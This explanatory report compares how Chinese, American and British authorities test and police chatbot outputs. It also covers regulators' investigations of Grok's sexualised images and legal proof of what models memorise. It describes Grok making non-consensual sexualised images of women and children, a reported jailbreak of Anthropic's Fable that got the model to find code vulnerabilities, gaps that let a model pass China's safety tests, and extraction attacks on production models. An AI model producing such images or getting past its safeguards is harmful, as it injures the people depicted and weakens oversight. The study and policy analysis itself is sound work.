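European officials generally start with a finding and then investigate whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. China sets tests and pass marks that chatbots must meet before they open to the public. American officials have no comparable federal law, so they rely on consumer law and voluntary agreements, and in June 2026 they also used export controls. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, has strong powers, but they don't yet cover many chatbots.

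### China's tests before launch

A company that wants to offer the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must first assess the chatbot's safety and file the results with the authorities. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in effect since November 2025, sets out how to do the assessment. It lists 31 kinds of risky content, from incitement to overthrow the socialist system to the unauthorised use of someone's likeness. The company writes three banks of questions and draws random samples from them.

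| Test | Smallest permitted bank | Smallest permitted sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers safe? | 2,000 questions | 1,000 graded by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Does the model refuse forbidden questions? | 500 questions | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Does it answer harmless questions? | 500 questions | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

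The model has to reach 90 percent with both the human and the software graders, and the company must update the banks at least once a month. The company also has people review at least 4,000 items of each type of training data, such as text or images, and 96 percent must be acceptable.

A sample of 1,000 gives a fairly reliable result. A model that fails on 12 percent of such questions would pass a single check no more than about 3 percent of the time, while one that fails on 8 percent would pass about 99 percent of the time. But a 90 percent pass mark is lenient for dangerous material, since it allows 100 bad answers in every 1,000.

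A model could also pass overall despite failing every question on one subject. For example, the bank needs only 50 questions on the promotion of terrorism, or 2.5 percent of the total. The refusal test might not catch such a failure either. It needs only 20 questions on each of the more serious risks, so a sample of 300 would include about 12 on each, and the model may answer up to 15 questions that it should have refused.

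The company normally runs and grades the tests itself, sometimes with an outside evaluator. It files the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The regulator's provincial office reviews the filing and can question the chatbot directly, and the national office makes the final decision. An app that uses a model with an accepted filing goes through an easier local registration.

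A company that misses a required mark is rated "non-compliant" on that part of the assessment. The standard sets no penalty, but the company can't lawfully open its chatbot to the public without an accepted filing, so it has to fix the problem and try again. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a company that discovers illegal output after launch to stop it, retrain the model and report the matter. Officials can suspend the service if the company refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious.

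China is the clearest case of a state setting the standard of evidence in advance. A Chinese company and its regulator know the sample size and the pass mark before testing begins. Under the EU nudification ban, Halden and the AI Office could argue for months about whether 14 images from 20 attempts are enough evidence.

The arrangement is less strict than it looks from the numbers, because the company writes the questions. The standard recommends using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, so the regulator's own tests are probably more informative than the company's. The standard is formally a recommendation, but officials give it force by using it to judge filings. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research institute that translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, doubts that officials can enforce the stricter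 parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

#### What the tests suppress

Many of the 31 risks, such as discrimination, defamation, breaches of privacy and copyright infringement, would be familiar to a European regulator. But the first group concerns "socialist core values" and covers content that harms the national image, undermines national unity or incites people to subvert state power. The standard doesn't define these phrases or mention particular events, so companies have to guess where the limit lies and have good reason to be cautious.

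The test for harmless questions reduces this caution a little, since a chatbot that refuses everything about politics will fail. The bank must include questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", and the chatbot has to answer nearly all of them. Its answers must avoid the forbidden content, and under the standard, companies should also bring them closer to "mainstream perception".

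Companies must also keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and update it weekly, which lets them react quickly when a subject becomes sensitive. They must monitor what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" material. For a chatbot that runs on a phone or other device, the company must keep safety logs that can be uploaded or exported.

If an outside researcher shows that a Chinese chatbot won't discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, the refusal is probably a safeguard working as the state intended. The same method can measure privacy protection or censorship, and the pass rate alone doesn't show which was measured.

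### American consumer law

The United States has no general federal law limiting what an AI model may output, but copyright law and the criminal law on child abuse images still apply. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The act covers only publication, so it doesn't stop an app from making a fake nude for a user who keeps it private.

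The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, it must show that a company's claim would probably mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. If Halden advertised in America that its filter stops nearly every attempt to undress someone, the 14 images the charity got from 20 attempts would be useful evidence that the claim was misleading. If Halden had promised nothing, the FTC would have to argue that the app was unfair, which requires proof of substantial injury that people couldn't reasonably avoid and that the app's benefits don't outweigh.

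The US Federal Trade Commission can compel companies to hand over documents. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies with companion chatbots to explain how they test for and monitor harm to children. But it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Instead, it obtains an order against the company and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

The FTC has also become less willing to blame a tool's maker for what users might do with it. In 2024, it took action against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce detailed fake customer reviews. It withdrew the order in December 2025, saying the complaint had not established a violation and the order burdened AI innovation. A tester who shows only that a product can make something harmful may therefore struggle to persuade the agency to act.

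State attorneys general enforce similar state consumer laws. In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a tool for summarising patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that its accuracy claims were probably false, which Pieces denied. By the arithmetic in Kaur's table, a company would need about 300,000 tests without a severe hallucination to support such a claim, so a precise safety claim can be easier to challenge than a vague one.

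In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies about chatbots that encouraged users' delusions. They asked the companies to let independent testers examine models before launch and publish the results without needing the companies' approval. The letter had no legal force, but the states that sent it can follow it with formal investigations.

States have also passed AI laws, including California's SB 53, which includes a narrow duty to report incidents. The future of these laws is uncertain. The law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft bill in Congress in June 2026 that would temporarily override some state AI laws. It also noted that the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

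### Early access for the government

US federal officials test some powerful models by agreement with the developers. In May 2026, the Commerce Department signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation said it would evaluate models before launch. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reports that the partnerships built on renegotiated agreements from the Biden administration.

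President Trump then signed an executive order on 2 June that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before launch. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, says the order provides for the National Security Agency to run classified tests. The order focuses on cybersecurity. Alston & Bird, another law firm, notes that it disclaims any authority to require a licence to develop or distribute a model.

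The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that outsiders therefore don't know which models it covers, who may see it, or whether a company that takes part may still share its model with foreign governments. That last point matters to the UK AI Security Institute, which depends on American companies for access to their models. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that smaller AI companies were unhappy because the administration could be giving the largest ones a head start.

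Keeping the questions secret makes the tests harder to train for, but officials could still publish the framework's scope and the standard a model has to meet. Unless they do, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat similar companies alike.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank on the right, warns that officials who vet models before launch could use their leverage to restrict speech, and cites China as the example. The American framework isn't known to contain anything like China's political tests. Still, a company can't easily refuse an unreasonable request from officials who might block its next product, and the government showed in June that it could block one.

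### How the government forced two models offline

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that it was an "is-informed letter", which the department uses to notify a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Anthropic now needed a licence before making its Mythos and Fable models available to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees.

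The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic had no way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both commercial models for everyone, including customers in the United States, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

The public information about the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published the same day, the company said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had told it verbally about a possible jailbreak, which essentially involved asking Fable to read a specific body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that the model had identified a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

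Anthropic said that before launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. It said none had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. It acknowledged that narrower jailbreaks existed and said it relied partly on monitoring to catch people who used them.

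If this account is accurate, the finding was weak by an auditor's standards. It showed that the model could produce certain outputs, but not that they gave an attacker anything new. A fair test would run the same code and request through several models and compare the results, which outsiders can't do without the code and the prompts. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in describing the jailbreak as harmless, and officials may have had evidence that they didn't share with the company.

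Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a model, almost no leading developer could launch anything. This is probably right in general, because every current safeguard has some weakness. The government could reply that the same weakness is more dangerous in a more capable model. Deciding between these arguments requires knowing what Fable could do once the jailbreak worked, which is what the public record covers least.

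Under export controls, the US Commerce Department only had to decide that Anthropic's models needed a licence. It didn't have to prove that the company had broken a rule, whereas the European Commission needs at least a prima facie finding of a breach before it can order interim measures against a model. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the usual rules on public notice and court review. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had not made the order public.

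Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Such a review might have been useful, since other parts of the government had already helped test Fable's safeguards.

In late June the department let some trusted partners use the models again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable returned worldwide the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it wasn't clear what changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic may have fixed the weakness, or officials may have decided that it had never been serious. Other developers can't tell from this case what would get their own models withdrawn or restored.

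The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to the German broadcaster DW. A request may have been enough to get OpenAI to comply after what had happened to Anthropic.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to assess it, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

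The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, accepted:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
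| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic standards for those controls, and try to convene the independent board committee that checks whether the company is keeping its promises |

A company can meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract. The auditor has no deadline for finishing any work, and the companies will write their own minimum standards. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim" to hold the board meetings by the end of January.

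The accord's controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. An auditor might therefore check whether a model gives instructions for making a nerve agent, but would have no reason under the accord to look for fake nudes, song lyrics or home addresses. The reported terms do not specify how much access the auditor gets or whether the results will be public. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators in their offices, so the change may be greater at the other four companies.

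In October the task force also told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. No new statute backed the instruction. However, Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that the FTC's chairman helps to lead the group. If a company falsely claimed in public to have an independent auditor, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive, which would give a voluntary promise a legal consequence.

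### Which chatbots British law misses

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires online services to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures against it. Parliament wrote the act mainly for social networks and search engines, so how it applies to a chatbot depends on the chatbot's features.

| Service | Does the Act require it to tackle illegal content? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot that searches the live internet | Yes, as a search service |
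| A chatbot or image tool that lets users share content with each other | Yes, in the same way as a social network |
| A standalone chatbot that writes its own answers, with no search or sharing | No |
| A standalone tool that makes pornographic images | No, but it must keep children out |

Two chatbots built on the same model can therefore have different legal duties. If Halden's app had a public gallery for users' images, Ofcom could ask what Halden had done to prevent fake nudes from appearing there. Halden could avoid most of those duties by removing the gallery, even if the app still made the same images for the same people. Ofcom faced this problem when it investigated X over Grok's sexualised images, because it could not examine the standalone Grok service in the same way.

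Ofcom can demand almost any information it needs from services covered by the Online Safety Act. It can require a company to run a test and let officials watch the results remotely. It can also appoint an expert to report on the company at the company's expense. The company may have to name a senior manager responsible for the reply, and giving false information is a crime. A tester who reports a weak filter to Ofcom could prompt the regulator to obtain the error rates and complaint records that only the company holds.

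Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases it can ask a court to make payment firms, advertisers or internet providers stop dealing with the service. The Act is a safeguard rule, so Ofcom has to show that the company assessed the risk badly or failed to take proportionate measures.

Many offences depend on what a person knew or intended, and a chatbot has no intention that a court would recognise. When an automated tool produces the content, the relevant state of mind under the Act is therefore generally that of whoever can be assumed to control the tool. This rule may be hard to apply when a user's wording produced an answer that the developer had tried to prevent.

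#### The consultation of December 2026

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers the power to extend the online safety rules to more AI services. On 8 December they began consulting on how to use it, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) announced. The consultation asks which services the rules should cover and what their providers should have to do. Its scope includes generators of images, video and audio, and agents that act for a user. It closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year.

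The department acknowledges that harm from chatbots is hard for regulators to find because the conversations are private and often last hours. Ofcom can see what users see on a social network, but it can't see their conversations with chatbots. Extending the Act won't by itself change that, so Ofcom will need tests, complaints or samples of companies' logs. The new rules will work better if they specify which records companies must keep.

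Even a broad extension of the Act would not cover some prohibited releases. The Act excludes intellectual property offences from its definition of illegal content, so a songwriter whose lyrics appear in a chatbot's answers would still have to go to court. The data protection authority would usually still handle a leaked home address. Instructions for a weapon would be covered only if giving them out was an offence, for example under terrorism law.

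### Who tests, who sees the results and who decides

| | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The company, before launch; the regulator can also test | The company, with government and outside testers by agreement | The company; the UK AI Security Institute by agreement; Ofcom can require tests from services under the Act |
| Who sees the results | The company and the regulator | The company, its chosen auditors and some officials | The company, and Ofcom when it asks |
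| Who decides | The internet regulator | A court in most consumer cases; the Commerce Department under export controls; the company under the accord | Ofcom, subject to appeal |
| What standard applies | Published pass marks | Deception or unfairness under consumer law; no published standard for the June withdrawal | Proportionate measures against illegal content |

Companies do most of the testing in all three countries. The countries differ mainly in what officials can do when a company's results look wrong. A Chinese official can refuse the filing and keep the chatbot from the public. In Britain, Ofcom can demand the underlying records from a service within its remit. An American official relying only on the accord can complain to the company, although the June order showed that the government can go much further when it sees a threat to national security.

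Regulators in all three countries give the public little to check. China publishes its pass marks but not companies' answers to the test questions. In Britain, Ofcom publishes many of its decisions, usually after a long investigation and without the company's confidential evidence. In the United States, the public may learn more from the auditors at Anthropic and OpenAI than from the government, unless the companies redact too much.

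Suppose a tester gets working nerve agent instructions from a standalone chatbot. In China, the regulator could order the company to correct the model and suspend the service if it refused. In Britain, the tester could report the finding to the UK AI Security Institute, which could press the developer to fix the model but could not order it to. Ofcom would have no power over the chatbot until the new regulations take effect. In the United States, the Commerce Department might force the model offline the same evening, or it might do nothing and the tester would have no right to know why.

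## How did regulators handle the sexualised images made by Grok?

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the company that also owned the social network X when this case began. Users can ask Grok's X account to make or alter a picture, and it posts the result publicly. In the last days of 2025, people began using it on a huge scale to undress or sexualise women and children in ordinary photographs. Because the images were public, outsiders could count them, which they can rarely do with a chatbot's outputs. By early December 2026, several authorities had spent most of a year investigating, and none appears to have decided whether X or xAI broke the law.

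### The first three weeks

X launched Grok's image-editing feature on 29 December 2025. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) traces the surge in images to 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls both X and Grok's developer, xAI, posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

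*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, examined about 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. In 53 percent of them, people wore minimal clothing. According to AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), Google's Gemini model classified 2 percent of all the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger. That figure apparently includes children who were fully clothed, so it isn't an estimate of sexualised images of children.

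The first response was a post from Grok's own account that admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised an urgent fix, as quoted in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026). The chatbot may have written the post without anyone at xAI approving it, so a regulator would want the same admission from an employee or an internal document.

An X spokesperson put the responsibility on users. According to TechSpot, the spokesperson said that X removes illegal content and suspends accounts, and that anyone using Grok to make such content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". That reply might matter in a criminal case against a user, but it doesn't help a regulator judge whether X's own safeguards were adequate.

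On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), X limited image-making by Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but paying users could still undress people in images, and Futurism noted that Grok's website still let anyone do so for free. The standalone app had similar problems. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

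On 14 January, X said that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, even for paying users. The restriction didn't apply to the app or the website. X also declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

### How researchers reached three million

On 22 January, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. Conger and colleagues published a separate estimate for the New York Times the same day. The three early counts used different periods and definitions:

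| | Bouchaud | Conger and colleagues | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period examined | 25 December to 1 January | 1 to 7 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images examined | About 20,000 | 525,000 | Random sample of 20,000 |
| What counted | People in minimal clothing | Sexualised images of women | Realistic images of people in sexual poses, underwear, swimwear or similar, or with sexual fluids |
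| Share found | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
| Projected total | None | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The CCDH's sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, of which 101 appeared to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The CCDH applied those shares to the roughly 4.62 million images that Grok's account had posted:

12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

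101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

Because the sample was so large, the sampling error in the first total is only about 30,000 images either way. The figure for children is proportionally much less certain because it comes from 101 images, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19,000 to 28,000.

Grading mistakes could matter more than chance. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* urges some caution because an AI tool identified the sexualised images. The CCDH put the tool's F1 score at 95 percent, a measure that combines the share of its flags that were right with the share of relevant images it found. The score is good but covers sexualised images in general. Sexualised images of children made up one in 200 of the sample, so if a grader had wrongly put one in 400 of the other images in that category, about half of the flags for it would have been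 false.

Human reviewers could have caught such errors. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) describes the classification as AI-assisted, and a CCDH spokesperson told South West Londoner that the sample was "manually reviewed". If reviewers looked only at the images the tool had flagged, the true number could be higher. They also had to guess ages from appearance, which is especially hard with older teenagers.

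Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, had earlier estimated about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it watched on 31 December. The CCDH's total works out at about 190 a minute. The two figures are compatible because Copyleaks watched only part of the output, on the day the surge began, and counted only images that seemed non-consensual. Such rates mean little without a description of what the researchers sampled.

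X could have settled much of this by publishing its own count of the images. X and xAI did not respond when Conger and colleagues asked for comment.

### What the estimate proves in law

The CCDH sampled images that Grok had made for users, so its estimate is evidence of what the product did, not just what it could do in a test. Outsiders rarely have evidence this strong, but it doesn't show that Grok made 3 million prohibited releases.

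Because the CCDH did not look at what users had asked for, it couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of invented ones, or tell whether a real person had consented. Its definition of sexualised images also included swimwear, and laws on intimate images may not cover a picture of an adult in a bikini.

In a criminal court, prosecutors would need specific images and would have to establish what each one shows and who was responsible for it. They could start with the 101 images in the sample, but the other 23,000 or so are only a projection.

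The estimate is much more useful under the EU's Digital Services Act, which addresses systemic risks. Even if half the images were harmless, the other 1.5 million in 11 days would be hard to dismiss as a few users abusing the product. Conger and colleagues also reached a total in the millions using a narrower definition, so the result is less likely to depend on one group's grading.

X could object that the estimate covers the whole world, while Ofcom has to consider people in Britain and the European Commission has to consider people in the EU. The objection is probably weak for public posts, because people in both places could open them. A regulator can also ask X for viewing figures.

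The sample also provides some evidence about X's moderation. Holyrood reported that 29 of the 101 images of children were still in public posts on 15 January, which would be about 6,700 images if projected in the same way. Engadget reported that some images remained available at their direct web addresses after X had removed the posts. British law requires a platform to remove illegal content swiftly once it knows about it, so Ofcom would also need X's records of when it learned of each image to judge whether X complied.

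Researchers who collect this evidence risk being sued or blocked. Musk's company sued the CCDH in 2023 for collecting data from X to study hate speech. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into AI-generated sexual images on the platform.

### Did the restrictions work?

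Outside checks suggest that X's changes only partly worked. Soon after 14 January, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account largely ignored requests for pictures of women in bikinis but still produced images of them in other close-fitting clothes. In a separate Reuters test, Grok still made sexualised images even when told that the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

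In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation by WIRED magazine had found explicit fake images of well-known women still on Grok's platform. xAI removed the links WIRED had uncovered. Leaving the images up was clearly a moderation failure, but their presence doesn't show that Grok was still making such images in June, because some could have been made earlier.

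None of these checks measured how often the new restrictions failed. The best comparison would have been to repeat the CCDH's sampling on images posted after 14 January, using the same definition and grader. That would still have missed what people made privately in the app, where the restrictions were weakest and only xAI had the records.

### What each authority has to prove

The investigations concern the same images but ask different legal questions. Only some of what the authorities demanded is public.

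| Authority | Legal basis | What it must prove | Evidence sought | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act | X assessed the risk of illegal content badly, took inadequate measures against it or removed it too slowly | Binding information requests; tests with Ofcom's own accounts | Open, with no provisional decision announced |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act, Articles 34, 35 and 42 | X failed to assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok's features, or to report on them before launch | Internal documents about Grok | Open, with no decision |
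| Irish Data Protection Commission | EU data protection law (GDPR), Articles 5, 6, 25 and 35 | X used personal data unlawfully, built in too few protections or failed to assess the impact | Not public | No decision known |
| French prosecutors | Criminal law | A particular person or company committed an offence | Material from a search of X's Paris office | Under investigation in March; no trial known |
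| California's attorney general | State laws on sexual deepfakes, child abuse images and unfair business practices | A breach of one of those laws | Proof that xAI was acting to stop the images | No outcome known |

#### Ofcom

Ofcom was the first European regulator to act. It contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. X replied on time, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. X's duties include updating its risk assessment before making any significant change to the service (Ofcom, 2026). When X announced its restrictions that week, Ofcom welcomed them but continued investigating, because changes made in January couldn't show whether X had met its duties in December.

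Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information the following week. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) confirmed that it could not investigate illegal images made by the standalone Grok service. It was still considering whether xAI had broken the separate rule on keeping children away from pornography.

According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom's researchers also planned to test X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. Such tests let a regulator rely less on the company's description of its safeguards.

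Ofcom opened its investigation after reports about Grok, but the first visible result concerned a weakness that Ofcom said was not directly related to them. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that, under specific conditions, some accounts whose users had not proved they were adults could still see pornography on X. X fixed this at once. In October, Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful material, without deciding whether X had broken those rules, and concentrated on illegal content.

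#### The European Commission

The European Commission opened its case on 26 January. Earlier that month, it had ordered X to keep internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to people's physical and mental health, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

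The Commission is also examining whether X sent it the risk report that the Act requires before a platform launches a feature with a critical impact. This may be the easiest breach to prove. The Commission knows whether it received a report, so the main dispute would be whether the feature's impact was critical enough to require one. Proving that X's safeguards were inadequate is harder, because the Commission has to establish what X knew and what else it could reasonably have done.

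This case, too, continued after X changed Grok's image feature. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in January that the Commission was also analysing risks beyond that feature, Euronews (2026) reported. The Commission can inspect X's premises or impose interim measures if it considers the company's response insufficient, according to The Paypers. When the Commission opened proceedings, national regulators lost the power to pursue the same potential breaches, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. The Irish media regulator, which would otherwise have a leading role because X's European company is in Ireland, is assisting the Commission instead.

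In an earlier case, the Commission took two years to fine X €120 million. At the same pace, it would reach a decision on Grok in early 2028. X has asked an EU court to annul the earlier fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's challenge, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026).

#### Data protection authorities

The Irish authority opened its inquiry in February. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* observes that regulators had begun to treat the images as potentially unlawful uses of personal data as well as harmful content. On this view, a woman whose photograph Grok altered doesn't have to show that her case was part of a systemic risk. The authority can ask what lawful basis X had for using her picture and whether X assessed the likely effects in advance. Data protection law also requires a company to be able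 to show that it complied, so missing records would count against X.

Britain's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, began a similar investigation on 3 February. It covers xAI as well as X, and Grok's development as well as its use, so it can examine the standalone service that Ofcom could not.

#### Prosecutors and American states

French ministers reported X to prosecutors in January, calling the content "manifestly illegal", according to Zeale. Investigators searched X's Paris office on 3 February as part of a wider criminal inquiry into the platform, and X called the search politically motivated. In March, Le Monde reported that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. This remains a suspicion, and proving it would require evidence of Musk's intent, such as messages, which the CCDH's sample does not contain.

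California's attorney general opened an investigation in mid-January and soon sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop the images. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* reports that X rejected the allegations and said it had taken measures to stop users from making explicit edits. A state can sue without first showing that a platform assessed its risks badly, but it has to show that its own statutes cover the images and persuade a court that the company, not only the user, is liable.

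Indonesia and Malaysia acted much faster, temporarily blocking Grok in January. A block stops new images in one country almost immediately, but it also prevents every lawful use of the chatbot there and does not determine whether the company broke any rule.

### What X left out of its risk reports

X's yearly risk reports could have alerted the Commission to the danger before the images appeared, but Vergnolle found that none of the three assessed Grok.

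X might argue that Grok was a separate product from another company. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok, which comes in three variants, is either part of X's own service or a related system. Either way, the reports should have covered it. X's argument would be more plausible for the standalone app than for an account that posts images directly on X.

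The reports also seem to have misjudged a risk they did cover. One called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as a "low risk item" because X considered its controls sufficient. Vergnolle found that the sections on protecting minors dealt mostly with checking ages and controlling children's access to the platform. Those measures don't protect a child who has never used X but whose photograph someone else uploads.

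Vergnolle sees a similar neglect in xAI's staffing, citing press reports of internal documents. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, while Grok had 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year, according to an outside estimate. The reported team size gives investigators a reason to ask who tested the image feature before launch and whether anyone could have delayed it, but it doesn't prove that the safeguards were inadequate, since other teams may have worked on them.

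An auditor who checks only the claims in a risk report will miss a product that the report omits. To notice the omission, the auditor or the Commission would have to list the platform's features and compare them with the report. This would have been easy with Grok, which was answering users in public.

Vergnolle wants the Commission to use this case to define what counts as a related system, so that platforms can't leave out services they have integrated. A clear definition would have forced X to cover Grok in its report. X could still have rated the risk as low, as it did with child abuse material, and anyone challenging that rating would have needed evidence from outside the report.

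## What proof have courts and data protection authorities accepted?

It was clear that Grok had made the images on X, but when a chatbot prints a song or a home address, the two sides may also disagree about where the text came from. The model may have memorised it from its training data, found it through a web search, copied it from the user's prompt or produced it by chance. A court in Munich has accepted fairly simple proof of where such text came from. Data protection authorities have decided much less, and a court annulled their best-known fine.

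### How researchers measure memorisation

Researchers usually prove that a model has memorised training data by extraction, which means getting the model to output that data. According to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026), a match with the training data counts as evidence only if it is too long to be a coincidence. The usual minimum is 50 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), or about 37 words. A shorter match may be a common phrase or may repeat words supplied by the prompt.

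Careful researchers also run a negative control by repeating the test on text the model can't have seen, such as a novel published after its training. Any "memorisation" they find there is a false positive. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that no claim of memorisation is valid without a matched comparison like this. It also criticises two studies that concluded extraction is unreliable evidence because models can complete text they never trained on. Neither study had removed near-copies of the training data from its "unseen" text, so the models may well have memorised those passages.

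Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They counted a passage as memorised if the model had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of reproducing it word for word when given the text just before it. Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from Books3, a large collection of pirated books, but almost all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. Given the opening words of *Harry Potter*, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

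The controls support these results. In one control, a novel published in 2025, the most likely passage was about ten trillion times too improbable to count, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

An average is therefore little help in judging any one author's claim. Each of the models had memorised less than 0.4 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its training data. Cooper and colleagues note that such differences make it harder for authors to sue as a single class. The differences also weaken a developer's argument that memorisation is a rare bug, because rarity does not answer a claim by the copyright owner of a book the model can recite.

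### Books recovered from commercial models

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four of these chatbots in August and September 2025, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). The table shows their results for the first *Harry Potter* novel.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Jailbreak needed? | Cost of the main run |
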